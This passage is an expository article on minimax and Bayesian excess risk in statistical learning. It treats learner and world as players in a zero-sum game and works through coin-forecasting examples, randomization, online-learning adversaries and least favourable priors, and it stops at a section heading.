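# Minimax and Bayesian excess risk in statistical learning, and which player moves first

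## Learners, excess risk and zero-sum games

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a method can predict new cases from a limited number of examples. One of its main measures is excess risk, which is how much worse the method predicts than the best predictor one could choose if one knew the probability distribution behind the data.

A method's excess risk depends on the data distribution, which the people using the method do not know. Statisticians have two standard ways to evaluate a method without knowing the distribution. The minimax approach uses the method's excess risk on the worst distribution in some class. The Bayesian approach averages its excess risk over the class, weighted by a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible data distributions. Both approaches describe a game between a learner, who chooses the method, and the world, which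 chooses the distribution. The games differ in which player commits first and what the other player then sees.

### From training data to excess risk

Training data consist of n examples, each a pair of an input x (an email, say) and an output y (whether it is spam). The examples come independently from one distribution w in a class W of candidates. A learning algorithm A takes the n examples and a new input and returns a prediction. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, while squared loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and y. The risk of a fixed predictor is its expected loss on a new example from w, and the risk of an algorithm also averages over the possible training sets.

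Risk on its own is a poor measure of skill, because some problems are hard for everybody. If the output is the toss of a fair coin and the inputs have no bearing on it, every predictor errs half the time, as the course notes *Learning Framework, Limits and Trade-Offs* point out. Excess risk subtracts this unavoidable part. Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and Kasaei (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk*, define it as

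e(A, w) = (expected loss of A after n examples from w) − (expected loss of the best predictor for w).

A biased coin shows the subtraction at work. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability t, and a forecaster names a number a between 0 and 1 before the toss. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and charge squared loss. The loss is (1 − a)² with probability t and a² with probability 1 − t, so the expected loss is

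t(1 − a)² + (1 − t)a² = (a − t)² + t(1 − t).

The second term, the noise in the coin, does not depend on a, so even a forecaster who knew t exactly would incur it. Only the first term is excess risk. With t = 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25, of which 0.21 is noise and 0.04 is excess. A learner who does not know t might forecast the share of heads in n earlier tosses. The learner's excess risk is then the average squared distance between that share and t, which is t(1 − t)/n. It goes to zero as n grows, while the noise does not change.

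The "best predictor" in the definition depends on which predictors are allowed. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues allow all functions from inputs to outputs, so no predictor can beat the benchmark. Much of learning theory instead compares the learner with the best predictor in a fixed class, such as all spam filters that use a weighted count of words. If the best possible filter errs on 10% of emails, the best word-counting filter on 15%, and the learned filter on 18%, the excess risk is 8 percentage points against the first benchmark and 3 against the second. The 5-point difference is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to that class. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, observe that a Bayesian analysis has no such term unless the model or the prior is wrong, because it assumes that the data come from the model family.

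A problem is realizable when some predictor in the given class makes no errors. Both benchmarks are then zero, so risk and excess risk are equal. In *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, Sutherland (2025) contrasts this case with the "agnostic" one, in which the class may or may not contain a perfect predictor and the learner only has to come close to the best predictor in it. Predicting a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 is not realizable under zero-one loss for any class, because even the best guess, always heads, is wrong 30% of the time.

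### Worst case, average, prior and posterior

Since e(A, w) varies with w, two algorithms can each be better on some distributions. For example, suppose two learners see ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t, and each forecasts the eleventh. The first forecasts the share of heads so far, and the second ignores the data and always forecasts one half. The first learner's excess risk is t(1 − t)/10, which is never more than 0.025. The second's is (t − ½)², which reaches 0.25 when the coin has two heads or two tails. The first learner's worst-case excess risk is therefore a tenth of the second's. But if t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, as it might be for ordinary coins, the first learner's average excess risk is still about 0.025, while the second's is about 0.003.

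Worst-case evaluation scores an algorithm A by the largest value of e(A, w) over W. Average evaluation scores it by the mean of e(A, w) when w is drawn from a prior, such as the mint's distribution of biases. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (Majumdar, 2023), the worst case requires the learner to know only that w lies in W, whereas the Bayesian optimum requires it to know "nature's prior", the distribution from which w is really drawn. If the learner uses a different prior, the Bayesian figure no longer describes how it will perform.

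A learner with a prior updates it on the data to get the posterior, the distribution over w given the examples. For example, suppose a learner picks one of two coins at random, where the first lands heads with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. The prior puts probability 0.5 on each coin. After one toss of the chosen coin lands heads, the posterior puts probability 0.7 on the first coin.

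Mutual information measures how much the toss reveals about the coin. It is the average amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Learning theorists usually state it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identifying the coin with certainty would take log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and one toss provides about 0.08 nats on average. If the drawer held a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, one toss would provide the full 0.69.

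The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For the coins in the drawer, that event is heads, and the distance is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For the two-headed and two-tailed pair, the distance is 1, the maximum. When two distributions are close in total variation, it is hard to tell from a few examples which one produced them, but mistaking one for the other makes predictions only slightly worse if the loss is bounded.

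### Why the class of distributions needs limits

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that W cannot usefully contain every distribution, so a learner has to assume something. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version by counting. Its example has an unknown function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same nineteen numbers, and a learner who has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. In total, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) agree with these data, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to each possible value, even though 0 seems the natural answer. One of these functions is a cubic polynomial (in arithmetic modulo 19) that sends 0 to 9. Starting from a uniform prior over all functions does not help a Bayesian, because the posterior is uniform over the functions that remain and every value at 0 still has probability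 1/19.

Sutherland's lecture notes give a worst-case version that depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least c" have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single point either way, but can never label the left of two points yes and the right one no. If a class has VC dimension d and the learner gets at most d/2 examples, then for every learner that picks its predictor from the class there is a realizable distribution on which, with probability at least 1/7, it errs on more than an eighth of new cases.

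The proof uses 2m points that the class can label in every way. Each point is equally likely as an input and is labelled by a fair coin flip. The m examples cover at most half of the points, so the new input is unseen with probability at least one half. Any prediction on an unseen input is wrong with probability one half. The expected error, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so some labelling has an expected error of at least 1/4. The statement about 1/8 and 1/7 then follows from a standard inequality.

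The order of the quantifiers matters because the hard distribution depends on the learner and on m. Sutherland warns that the theorem does not produce a single distribution on which a learner fails at every sample size. When the VC dimension is infinite, the theorem rules out a guarantee, at any sample size, that holds for all distributions at once.

Such guarantees become possible again under restrictions, which can apply to the inputs instead of the labels. The classical theorem relies on inputs that are spread evenly over a large space. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that the original theorem no longer applies when the learner knows that the inputs are uneven, meaning that their Rényi entropy (a measure of spread) is small, though a modified version still does.

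It is less clear what justifies a restriction. Sutherland appeals to experience, which has shown that some classes of predictors work better than others. Ebtekar and colleagues, including Sutherland, object that learning from past problems which class to trust is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies to it. This seems right about ultimate justification, but we can still study what follows once a restriction is in place. Minimax and Bayesian analyses both start with a restriction. Minimax analysis needs a limited class W, and Bayesian analysis needs a prior that is not spread evenly over everything.

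### Zero-sum games and the advantage of moving second

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so a single number describes the outcome. One player tries to maximize it and the other tries to minimize it. The Stanford CS221 lecture slides *Games* use two-finger Morra as an example. Players A and B each show one or two fingers. If both show one, B pays A 2 dollars; if both show two, B pays A 4 dollars; if the hands differ, A pays B 3 dollars.

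The players normally show their hands at the same time. If A must instead go first while B watches, B shows the other number and A loses 3. If B goes first, B's best choice is to show one finger, which A matches to win 2. The game is therefore worth −3 or +2 to A, depending only on who goes first.

Moving second can never hurt, in this or any other zero-sum game. Let L be the most that A can guarantee when moving first, with a move a, and let U be the lowest ceiling that B can put on A's winnings when B moves first, with a move b. Now let them play a against b. A's payoff is at least L, because a guarantees L against every reply, and it is at most U, because b keeps A to U whatever A does. So L cannot exceed U. In symbols, as the course notes *Zero-sum games* prove it,

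max over a of min over b of u(a, b) ≤ min over b of max over a of u(a, b),

where u is the payoff to A. In Morra the inequality is strict, with a gap of 5.

So far each player has picked a definite action, or pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. A player who moves first with a mixed strategy reveals the probabilities but not the resulting action, which removes much of the second player's advantage. If A announces one finger with probability 7/12 and two fingers with probability 5/12, A's expected payoff is −1/12 whatever B does. It is also −1/12 if B goes first and announces the same probabilities. Moving second no longer gives an advantage, and minimax theorems state general conditions under which this happens.

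Randomizing can help a learner for the same reason. In an example from *Bayes and minimax risk*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, the unknown w is 0 or 1, the learner has no data, and a wrong guess has a loss of 1. Either definite guess has a worst-case loss of 1, since w may be the other value. A learner who guesses by flipping a fair coin has an expected loss of ½ whether w is 0 or 1, and no rule has a lower worst-case expected loss.

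Excess risk becomes a game of this kind when e(A, w) is the payoff. The learner picks an algorithm A to make it small, and the world picks a distribution w to make it large. In real learning, as in ordinary Morra, neither side sees the other's move. The learner does not know w, and the distribution of next year's emails or medical scans is seldom chosen with a particular algorithm in mind. A worst-case calculation still has to put the moves in some order, and Morra shows that the order can matter a great deal. The question is whether the world should move before or after a learner that must do well without knowing the distribution.

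## The excess-risk game played in each order

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues study the excess-risk game with each player moving first and find a problem with both orders. The 0.7 and 0.3 coins from the earlier example illustrate this.

The learner has one of the two coins, does not know which, and has to guess whether the next flip will be 1 (heads) or 0 (tails). The better guess, which is 1 for the first coin and 0 for the second, is wrong 30% of the time. The worse guess is wrong 70% of the time, so its excess risk is 0.4. The learner's excess risk is therefore 0.4 times the probability that it makes the worse guess.

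### The learner commits first

In the standard formulation, the world replies to the learner's algorithm, so the learner picks the one whose worst case is mildest. The outcome is the minimax excess risk,

min over A of max over w of e(A, w).

Suppose first that the learner has no data. If it always guesses 1, the world picks the 0.3 coin, and if it always guesses 0, the world picks the 0.7 coin, so the excess risk is 0.4 in both cases. A learner that guesses 1 with probability p has an excess risk of 0.4(1 − p) on the 0.7 coin and 0.4p on the 0.3 coin. The larger of these is smallest at p = ½, which guarantees the learner an excess risk of 0.2.

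Now suppose the learner sees one flip before it guesses. If it copies that flip, it guesses the less likely outcome with probability 0.3, whichever coin it has, so its excess risk is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. No rule has a smaller worst-case excess risk. Suppose a rule guesses 1 with probability p after seeing a 1 and with probability q after seeing a 0. It guesses the less likely outcome with probability 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3(1 − q) if the coin is the first, and 0.3p + 0.7q if it is the second. These two probabilities add up to 1 − 0.4(p − q), which is at least 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more, and the worst-case excess risk is at least 0.12.

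With three flips, the learner can go with the majority. The majority is wrong when two or three of the flips go against the coin's tendency, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The guarantee is then 0.0864. Two flips are no better than one, because they cancel out when they disagree, so the best guarantee is still 0.12.

### The world commits first

If the world reveals its coin before the learner chooses an algorithm, the learner guesses the side that coin favours and its excess risk is 0. The same is true in every problem of this kind, because Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues let the learner choose any algorithm, including one that ignores the data and always returns the best predictor for w. Once the learner knows w, it chooses that algorithm. The value of this version of the game is 0 however many flips the learner sees, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to learn from data.

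The standard order measures that difficulty, but it makes the odd assumption that the world tailors its distribution to the learner's algorithm. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest that this is probably why the statistician Bradley Efron called minimax theory pessimistic. They instead have the world move first but reveal only the probabilities with which it will draw w.

The odd assumption that the world knows the algorithm when it chooses the distribution matters more for some algorithms than for others. It matters a great deal for a learner who always guesses 1, because the excess risk is 0 on one coin and 0.4 on the other. A learner who copies the flip has an excess risk of 0.12 on both coins, so knowing the algorithm gives the world no advantage. In larger problems, even a good algorithm often does much better on some distributions than on others, so its worst case can be a poor guide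 to how it will do.

### Time, information and motive

In the minimax formula, "moving first" refers only to what the other player gets to see, not to when a player chooses or whether one side wants to hurt the other. The coin may be decades older than the algorithm, but the world still moves second in the formula. This order only means that one algorithm must have a guarantee that holds for every coin.

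In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study people who change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier work had assumed that the model leads and the people follow, but Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order depends on which side updates faster, rather than on which acts first in time. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter that their new emails will produce, so they lead. Zrnic and colleagues also cite drivers on a ride-sharing platform who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logged back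 on.

In one setting that Zrnic and colleagues study, which uses logistic regression (a standard method for estimating the probability of a label), both sides do better when the people move first. This could not happen in the excess-risk game, because that game is zero-sum and a change of order that helps one player hurts the other. The people in Zrnic and colleagues' setting want a good result for themselves, which need not be a bad result for the model.

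Some environments respond without any strategy. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a pricing algorithm that offers a discount on a new product. Customers buy it, come to like it and recommend it, and more people are then willing to pay full price, which helps the algorithm. A minimax guarantee holds regardless of motive for any response that ends before data collection starts, provided the resulting distribution is in the class W. Because it is so general, the guarantee may be far too cautious when the environment is indifferent or helpful.

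### What the world sees

The world might see the algorithm, the outcome of the learner's random draws, or the sample. The table gives the smallest excess risk the learner can guarantee in each case. In the rows where the world sees the sample, it can swap the coin before the flip the learner has to guess.

| What the world sees before it settles on a coin | No flips | One flip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the learner sees the coin | 0 | 0 |
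| The algorithm | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| The algorithm and the random draws | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| The algorithm and the sample | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The algorithm, the random draws and the sample | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without data, the excess risk the learner can guarantee rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if the world can see the learner's random draws. With one flip, seeing the draws makes no difference, because the learner's best rule is to copy the flip, which requires no random draws. The flip is also random, but the world must pick the coin without seeing it. If the world could see the flip and then swap the coin, the flip would give no information about the next one, and the guarantee would be the same as with no data.

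Hidden draws matter most in online learning, where the learner makes a long series of predictions and the world can choose a new outcome each time. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, describes a learner who must follow one of two experts in each of T rounds. A world that sees each pick can give the chosen expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0, so the learner's total loss is T. The two experts' losses add up to T, so the better expert loses at most T/2. The learner's regret, its total loss minus the better expert's, is therefore at least T/2.

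Orabona's remedy is to let the learner pick at random and make the world set the losses before it sees the current pick, though it may know all the earlier ones. If losses are between 0 and 1, some algorithm for d experts then has an expected regret of at most √(2T ln d) over T rounds. For two experts and 1,000 rounds, this is about 37, compared with at least 500 when the world sees each pick before setting the losses. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) has a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. If the best expert makes L mistakes, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 2L, while a randomized one can keep its expected number of mistakes close to L, plus a term that depends on the number of experts.

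Whether the world sees the learner's earlier picks is a separate matter. An adaptive adversary can respond to them, while an oblivious one has to fix the whole sequence in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that this distinction doesn't matter for deterministic algorithms, because an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out in advance everything it will do.

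In ordinary statistical learning, the sample and the new cases come from the same distribution, so the world cannot switch distributions between them. But someone might tamper with the sample. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares an adversary who sees the sample before corrupting it with one who must choose the corruptions before the sample is drawn.

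An example from Blanc and Valiant shows why seeing the sample helps the adversary. Suppose numbers are drawn uniformly from an unknown set, and the learner must estimate the set's size. In 10,000 draws, about 50 pairs will match if the set has a million members and about 500 if it has 100,000, so counting matches gives a good estimate from a small sample. But an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample and may delete a tenth of it, can remove all the matches, while an oblivious one, who has to commit beforehand, does not know which draws will match. Blanc and Valiant prove that when the numbers come from a range of size m, about √m draws are enough against the oblivious adversary, but the learner needs about m against the adaptive one (both up to logarithmic factors).

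They also prove that the gap is never more than polynomial when the data can take only finitely many values. Any algorithm that works on n examples against an oblivious adversary also works against the adaptive one if it is run on n examples picked at random from a larger sample, whose size grows at most as n⁴. The adversary sees the larger sample but does not know which examples the algorithm will use, so the random draw gives much of the protection that hiding the sample would. The restriction to finitely many values is needed, because later work that they cite found a task with infinitely many possible values that is solvable against one kind of oblivious adversary but not against its adaptive counterpart.

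### The dispute over hidden random draws

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, objects that letting the world know everything about the learner except its random draws makes randomizing look better than it is. The algorithm in his title combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, the algorithm predicts the answer with more total weight behind it, and each expert who errs loses half its weight. When the algorithm errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If the best expert makes m mistakes, its weight is still (½)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. The algorithm therefore makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes.

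A randomized version makes each prediction with probability proportional to the total weight of the experts who favor it, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With n = 16 experts, the best of whom makes m = 10 mistakes, the bounds are about 34 for the deterministic version and 19 for the randomized one.

Yudkowsky imagines giving a copy of the random bits to an adversary who picks the data. The randomized algorithm would make the same predictions, but the better bound would no longer hold. He concludes that the improvement comes from assuming the adversary can't read part of the algorithm, and predicts that the deterministic version will do better on real problems, where the environment usually isn't anticipating the learner's choices. For example, if the learner knows that it has the 0.7 coin, always guessing 1 is wrong 30% of the time, while guessing 1 on a random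 70% of flips is wrong 42% of the time. One commenter on the post simulated experts who err independently, and found that the randomized version did worse on average and that both versions did far better than their bounds.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson agreed in a reply in the comments that randomness never helps on average when the distribution of inputs is fixed. A randomized algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of these must do as well as the mixture's average. But he argued that randomness can help a great deal when we do not know the distribution. In his example, a quarter of the bits in a string are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half. To find out which half contains the 1s in a string of 1,000 bits, any deterministic method needs to inspect 251 bits in the worst case. A method that inspects bits at random finds a 1 after about four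 on average, whatever the string.

Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics but suggested replacing "in the worst case" with a description of an adversary who "can perfectly read all of your mind except bits designated 'random'". Aaronson accepted that theorists typically assume such an adversary, and said they do so because they do not presume to know which inputs the environment will supply.

Aaronson also observed that one can generate the random bits after seeing the input, which seems to answer the charge that the exemption is arbitrary. Bits drawn after the input is fixed cannot have influenced it, whereas an algorithm's fixed habits can match the input by accident. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by splitting it around one of its elements. If it always uses the first element, it is slowest on lists that are already in order, which are common. This can happen without an adversary,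 and choosing the element at random prevents it. Steinhardt (2014), in *The Power of Noise*, likewise argues that the opponent need not be a superintelligence, since randomizing helps anyone playing rock-paper-scissors against a slightly better player.

People still disagree about how often a learner has a distribution it can rely on. Yudkowsky holds that once you know your probability distribution, you should work relative to that instead of assuming the worst, and Aaronson replied that this was "an enormous 'once'". Steinhardt adds that a program cannot check from a single input whether its inputs follow the distribution it was designed for, so a software component meant for reuse needs a guarantee that holds for every input. In the two-coin game without data, a learner with good reason to think that the 0.7 coin is 90% likely should guess 1. Its expected excess risk is then 0.04, compared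 with 0.2 for a random guess. A learner with no such reason can guarantee an expected excess risk of at most 0.2 by randomizing, but only 0.4 without randomizing.

### When averaging can replace randomizing

The learner does not need to randomize when it can average its predictions and the loss is convex, which means that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Suppose the learner has to forecast the probability of a 1 under squared loss, which is convex, again with no data. As before, its excess risk is the squared distance between its forecast and the coin's true probability. If it picks 0.7 or 0.3 at random, its excess risk is 0 half of the time and 0.16 the other half, averaging 0.08. If it always forecasts the average, 0.5, its excess risk is 0.04 on either coin.

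The same argument works for any randomized algorithm. Replacing its random prediction with the mean prediction, for each possible sample and new input, gives a deterministic algorithm whose expected loss is no higher on any distribution w. The best predictor for w stays the same, so the excess risk is no higher either. The learner therefore gains nothing from random draws that the world can't see.

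Averaging fails when the learner has to give a definite label, because there is no label halfway between 0 and 1. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) uses randomized predictions in problems where the learner cannot average the experts' advice. Orabona describes randomization as a way to make such problems convex. If the learner guesses 1 with probability p and the true label is y, it errs with probability |p − y|, which is a convex function of p. Choosing p is then like choosing a forecast, and p = ½ plays the same role in the guessing game as the forecast of 0.5 does under squared loss.

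## Letting the world choose a prior

If the world has to name its coin before the learner chooses an algorithm, the learner's excess risk is always 0. Player A had a similar problem in Morra, and solved it by announcing probabilities instead of a number of fingers. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues let the world do the same. The world announces a prior and draws the distribution w from it, but does not reveal w. The learner picks an algorithm and then receives n examples from w. This is the problem a Bayesian with a correct prior faces.

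Suppose the learner has no flips to learn from, and the world announces that it will choose between the 0.7 and 0.3 coins with equal probability. A learner who guesses 1 has an excess risk of 0.4 if the world drew the 0.3 coin and 0 if it drew the other, which averages 0.2. Guessing 0 gives the same average. Choosing at random therefore raises the excess risk the world can force from 0 to 0.2, which is also the lowest the learner could guarantee when it moved first.

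### How a prior affects each order of play

Write e(A, P) for the average of e(A, w) when the world draws w from the prior P. If the learner moves first, allowing the world to use a prior makes no difference. For any algorithm A, the average e(A, P) cannot exceed the largest e(A, w), and the world can reach that largest value by putting the whole prior on the worst w. Therefore

max over P of e(A, P) = max over w of e(A, w),

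and the minimax excess risk stays the same. Against a learner who always guesses 1, for example, an even prior gives the world 0.2, but choosing the 0.3 coin for certain gives it 0.4.

If the world moves first, the outcome is the maximin value,

max over P of min over A of e(A, P).

A prior that puts all its weight on one distribution is the same as naming w, and gives the world a payoff of 0. A prior that mixes several distributions gives the world a positive payoff, unless a single algorithm can match the best predictor for each of them.

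The maximin value is never larger than the minimax excess risk, because the learner can do at least as well moving second as moving first. The difference between the two is the duality gap.

The gap between the minimax and maximin values can be as large as the loss allows. In an example from the IISc notes, the world picks a whole number and the learner, who has no data, loses 1 if it names a smaller number. If the learner moves first, even with a randomized rule, the world can pick a number so large that the learner almost certainly falls short, so the minimax value is 1. If the world moves first, the learner can name a number that a draw from the announced prior will almost never exceed, so the maximin value is 0. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the excess-risk game has no such gap.

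When the conditions hold, the world-first order is often easier to analyse. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that it is enough to find a good algorithm for each prior separately. In the learner-first order, one algorithm has to work for every distribution.

### Bayes excess risk

The Bayes excess risk is the smallest average excess risk that a learner can achieve when it knows the prior. Xu and Raginsky define it as the difference between two expected losses:

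Bayes excess risk = R(Y | X, Zⁿ) − R(Y | X, W).

Here X is the new input, Y is the output to predict, Zⁿ is the n examples, and W is the distribution that the world drew. The first term is the smallest expected loss of any rule that predicts Y from X and Zⁿ. The second is the smallest expected loss of an "omniscient" rule that sees W. The learner's algorithm does not affect the second term, so the algorithm with the lowest average loss also has the lowest average excess risk.

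Suppose the world chooses between the two coins with equal probability and the learner sees one flip. The omniscient rule errs 30% of the time. If the flip is a 1, the learner assigns posterior probability 0.7 to the first coin, so the next flip is a 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The learner guesses 1 and errs 42% of the time, and by symmetry its error rate is the same after a 0. The Bayes excess risk is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12.

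Xu and Raginsky interpret this subtraction as dividing uncertainty into two parts. The 0.30 is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome and remains even if one knows W. The 0.12 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing W and which more data can reduce. They prove that the epistemic part is never negative, because the omniscient rule could use W to simulate n examples and then predict as the learner would. They also prove that it never increases with n, because a learner can ignore an extra example.

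Some earlier work defined epistemic uncertainty as R(Y | X) − R(Y | X, W), the difference in risk between a learner who has seen no examples and the omniscient rule. This definition does not depend on the data, so for the two coins it gives 0.2 however many flips the learner has seen. Xu and Raginsky object that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data come in.

### Least favourable priors for the two coins

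Let p be the prior probability of the first coin, the one that lands 1 with probability 0.7. A learner who knows the prior gains nothing from random draws, as Aaronson noted, so after one flip it has four deterministic rules to choose from:

- Copying the flip has an excess risk of 0.12 on either coin, and so 0.12 on average for any p.
- Always guessing 1 has an average excess risk of 0.4(1 − p).
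- Always guessing 0 has an average excess risk of 0.4p.
- Guessing the opposite of the flip has an excess risk of 0.28 on either coin, so it is never the best choice.

The Bayes excess risk is therefore min(0.12, 0.4p, 0.4(1 − p)). At p = 0.1 it is 0.04, because the prior favors the second coin so strongly that a single flip cannot change the learner's guess. The value rises to 0.12 at p = 0.3, stays there until p = 0.7, and then falls.

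A prior is least favourable if no other prior has a larger Bayes excess risk. Every p from 0.3 to 0.7 is least favourable here. The maximin value is 0.12, the same as the minimax excess risk, so the duality gap is zero.

The table gives the Bayes excess risk for up to three flips. The values for p = 0.7 and p = 0.9 are the same as those for 0.3 and 0.1.

| Flips seen | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
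|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.086 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.086 |

The largest value in each row is in the last column, and it matches the minimax excess risk for that number of flips. A second flip does not help when p = 0.5, but it does when p = 0.3, because the learner can use the prior if the flips disagree. With two flips, p = 0.5 is therefore the only least favourable prior.

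### A test for minimax rules

Finding a minimax algorithm directly is usually hard, because it requires minimizing a maximum over all possible algorithms. A common shortcut is to start from a prior. In *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, Hodges and Lehmann credit this method to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it from 1939 on, and call it "completely satisfactory" whenever the minimax estimate is also the Bayes estimate for some prior.

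The method relies on this test. Let A* be a Bayes rule for the prior P, meaning no algorithm has a smaller average excess risk under P. If the worst-case excess risk of A* equals its average under P, then A* is minimax and P is least favourable.

Mackey, Kumar and Zhang (2015), in *Lecture 9*, prove this in two short chains of inequalities. They work with expected loss, but the same steps hold for excess risk. For any other algorithm A,

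max over w of e(A, w) ≥ e(A, P) ≥ e(A*, P) = max over w of e(A*, w).

The first step holds because a maximum is at least as large as an average, the second because A* is a Bayes rule for P, and the third by assumption. So no algorithm has a smaller worst case than A*. If A* is the only Bayes rule for P, the second inequality is strict for every other algorithm, so A* is the only minimax rule.

For any other prior Q,

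min over A of e(A, Q) ≤ e(A*, Q) ≤ max over w of e(A*, w) = e(A*, P).

The left-hand side is the Bayes excess risk under Q and the right-hand side is the Bayes excess risk under P, so no prior is worse for the learner than P.

Hoff (2013) points out in *Minimax estimation* that the condition is demanding. The average excess risk of A* equals its maximum only if P puts all its weight on distributions where that excess risk is largest. The easiest case to recognize is a Bayes rule whose excess risk is the same on every distribution. Copying one flip is such a rule, with an excess risk of 0.12 on both coins. It is also the only Bayes rule for p = 0.5, so it is the only minimax rule.

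A Bayes rule can fail the test even if its prior is least favourable. With no flips and p = 0.5, always guessing 1 is a Bayes rule with an average excess risk of 0.2, but its worst case is 0.4. Guessing 0 or 1 with equal probability is also a Bayes rule for this prior, and it passes because its excess risk is 0.2 on both coins. When several rules tie under the least favourable prior, the learner still has to find one that limits excess risk on every distribution, and that rule may need random draws even though a Bayesian would not.

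### Forecasting a coin of unknown bias

The test also gives the minimax forecast for a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability t, anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner sees S heads in n tosses and forecasts the next toss under squared loss. As before, its excess risk is the average squared distance between its forecast and t. If it forecasts the share of heads, S/n, the excess risk is t(1 − t)/n, which peaks at 1/(4n) for a fair coin.

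The world's best prior, called a least favourable prior, has to favour noisy coins while leaving the learner unsure which coin it has. If the prior put all its weight on t = ½, where the tosses are noisiest, the learner would forecast ½ and have no excess risk.

A convenient family to search is the Beta(c, c) priors, whose density is proportional to t^(c−1)(1 − t)^(c−1). With c = 1 the prior is uniform, and larger values of c concentrate it around ½. Under squared loss the Bayes forecast is the posterior mean, as Xu and Raginsky note, and for a Beta(c, c) prior this is

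(S + c)/(n + 2c).

It is the share of heads the learner would have if it had also seen c extra heads and c extra tails. The forecast differs from t by

[(S − nt) + c(1 − 2t)]/(n + 2c).

The first term in the brackets has mean zero and variance nt(1 − t), while the second does not depend on the tosses. The excess risk is therefore

[nt(1 − t) + c²(1 − 2t)²]/(n + 2c)².

Since (1 − 2t)² = 1 − 4t(1 − t), the numerator equals

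c² + (n − 4c²)t(1 − t).

If c = √n/2, the term that depends on t disappears. The prior is then Beta(√n/2, √n/2), and the forecast is

(S + √n/2)/(n + √n),

with an excess risk of

1/(4(1 + √n)²)

for every t. The forecast is a Bayes rule with constant excess risk, so it is minimax and the prior is least favourable. Mackey and colleagues and Hoff both derive this result as a way to estimate t, which amounts to the same problem. Explicit solutions of this kind go back at least to Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, who worked out minimax estimates under squared error for several problems and also solved some prediction problems.

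With 100 tosses, the prior is Beta(5, 5) and the forecast is (S + 5)/110. After 60 heads, the learner forecasts 0.591 instead of 0.6. The learner's excess risk is 1/484, or about 0.00207, while forecasting the share of heads has a worst-case excess risk of 0.0025. Other priors in the family are easier for the learner. The Bayes excess risk is about 0.0016 under the uniform prior, which includes many lopsided coins whose tosses have little noise, and about 0.0012 under Beta(50, 50), which gives the learner too much information about t.

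The minimax forecast is better than the share of heads only for coins that are roughly fair. With 100 tosses, this means t between about 0.29 and 0.71. Hoff notes that the range shrinks as n grows, and with 10,000 tosses it is only about 0.43 to 0.57. For a two-headed coin, the share of heads is exactly right, while the minimax forecast after 100 heads is only 0.955.

The answer also depends on the loss function. Dividing the squared error by t(1 − t) makes errors on lopsided coins count for more, and the share of heads then has a constant excess risk of 1/n. Hoff shows that under this loss the share of heads is minimax and the uniform prior is least favourable.

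It also matters that the payoff is excess risk rather than expected loss. A learner who always forecasts ½ has an expected loss of ¼ on every coin, and no forecast does better than ¼ on a fair coin. If expected loss were the payoff, this strategy would be minimax even though it ignores the data, and the least favourable prior would put all its weight on the fair coin.

### Other least favourable priors

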